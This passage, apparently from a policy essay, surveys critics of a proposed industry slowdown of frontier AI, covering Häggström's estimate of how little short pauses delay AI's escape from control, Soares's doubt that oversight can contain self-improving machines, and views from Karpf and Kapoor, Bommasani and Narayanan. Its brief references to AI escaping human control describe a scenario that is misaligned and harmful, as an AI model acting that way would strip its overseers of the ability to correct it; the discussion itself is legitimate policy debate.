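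Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would delay AI's escape from control by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait. With the 20% speedup in the earlier example, the delay would be only 14 days. He favours stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. If rivals are only a few months behind, most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness, and nobody can estimate with much confidence how far governments or competitors would change course because a leading company had stopped.

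Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that the July statement plays down the danger. He doubts that better security and oversight would control a machine that improves itself. This is a serious objection to treating a short delay as a solution. It is a less serious objection to preparing the tools for a delay, because a longer halt would need the same ways of checking.

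Some critics doubt that the danger justifies a slowdown. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Giansiracusa says that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, and sees no real cause for concern. That article responded to Anthropic's June evidence. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is harder to dismiss but does not show that the acceleration will continue.

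Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Amodei's company was in the lead when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and a uniform slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits and the conditions for lifting them, but not a reason to have no limits.

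In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, slowing frontier AI development by six months would help less than using those months to repair software, prepare hospitals and train regulators. Much of that work needs no agreement with a rival company or country. But it would not protect against faults that pass from one model to the next inside a company, which outside institutions may not discover until the finished model is in use.
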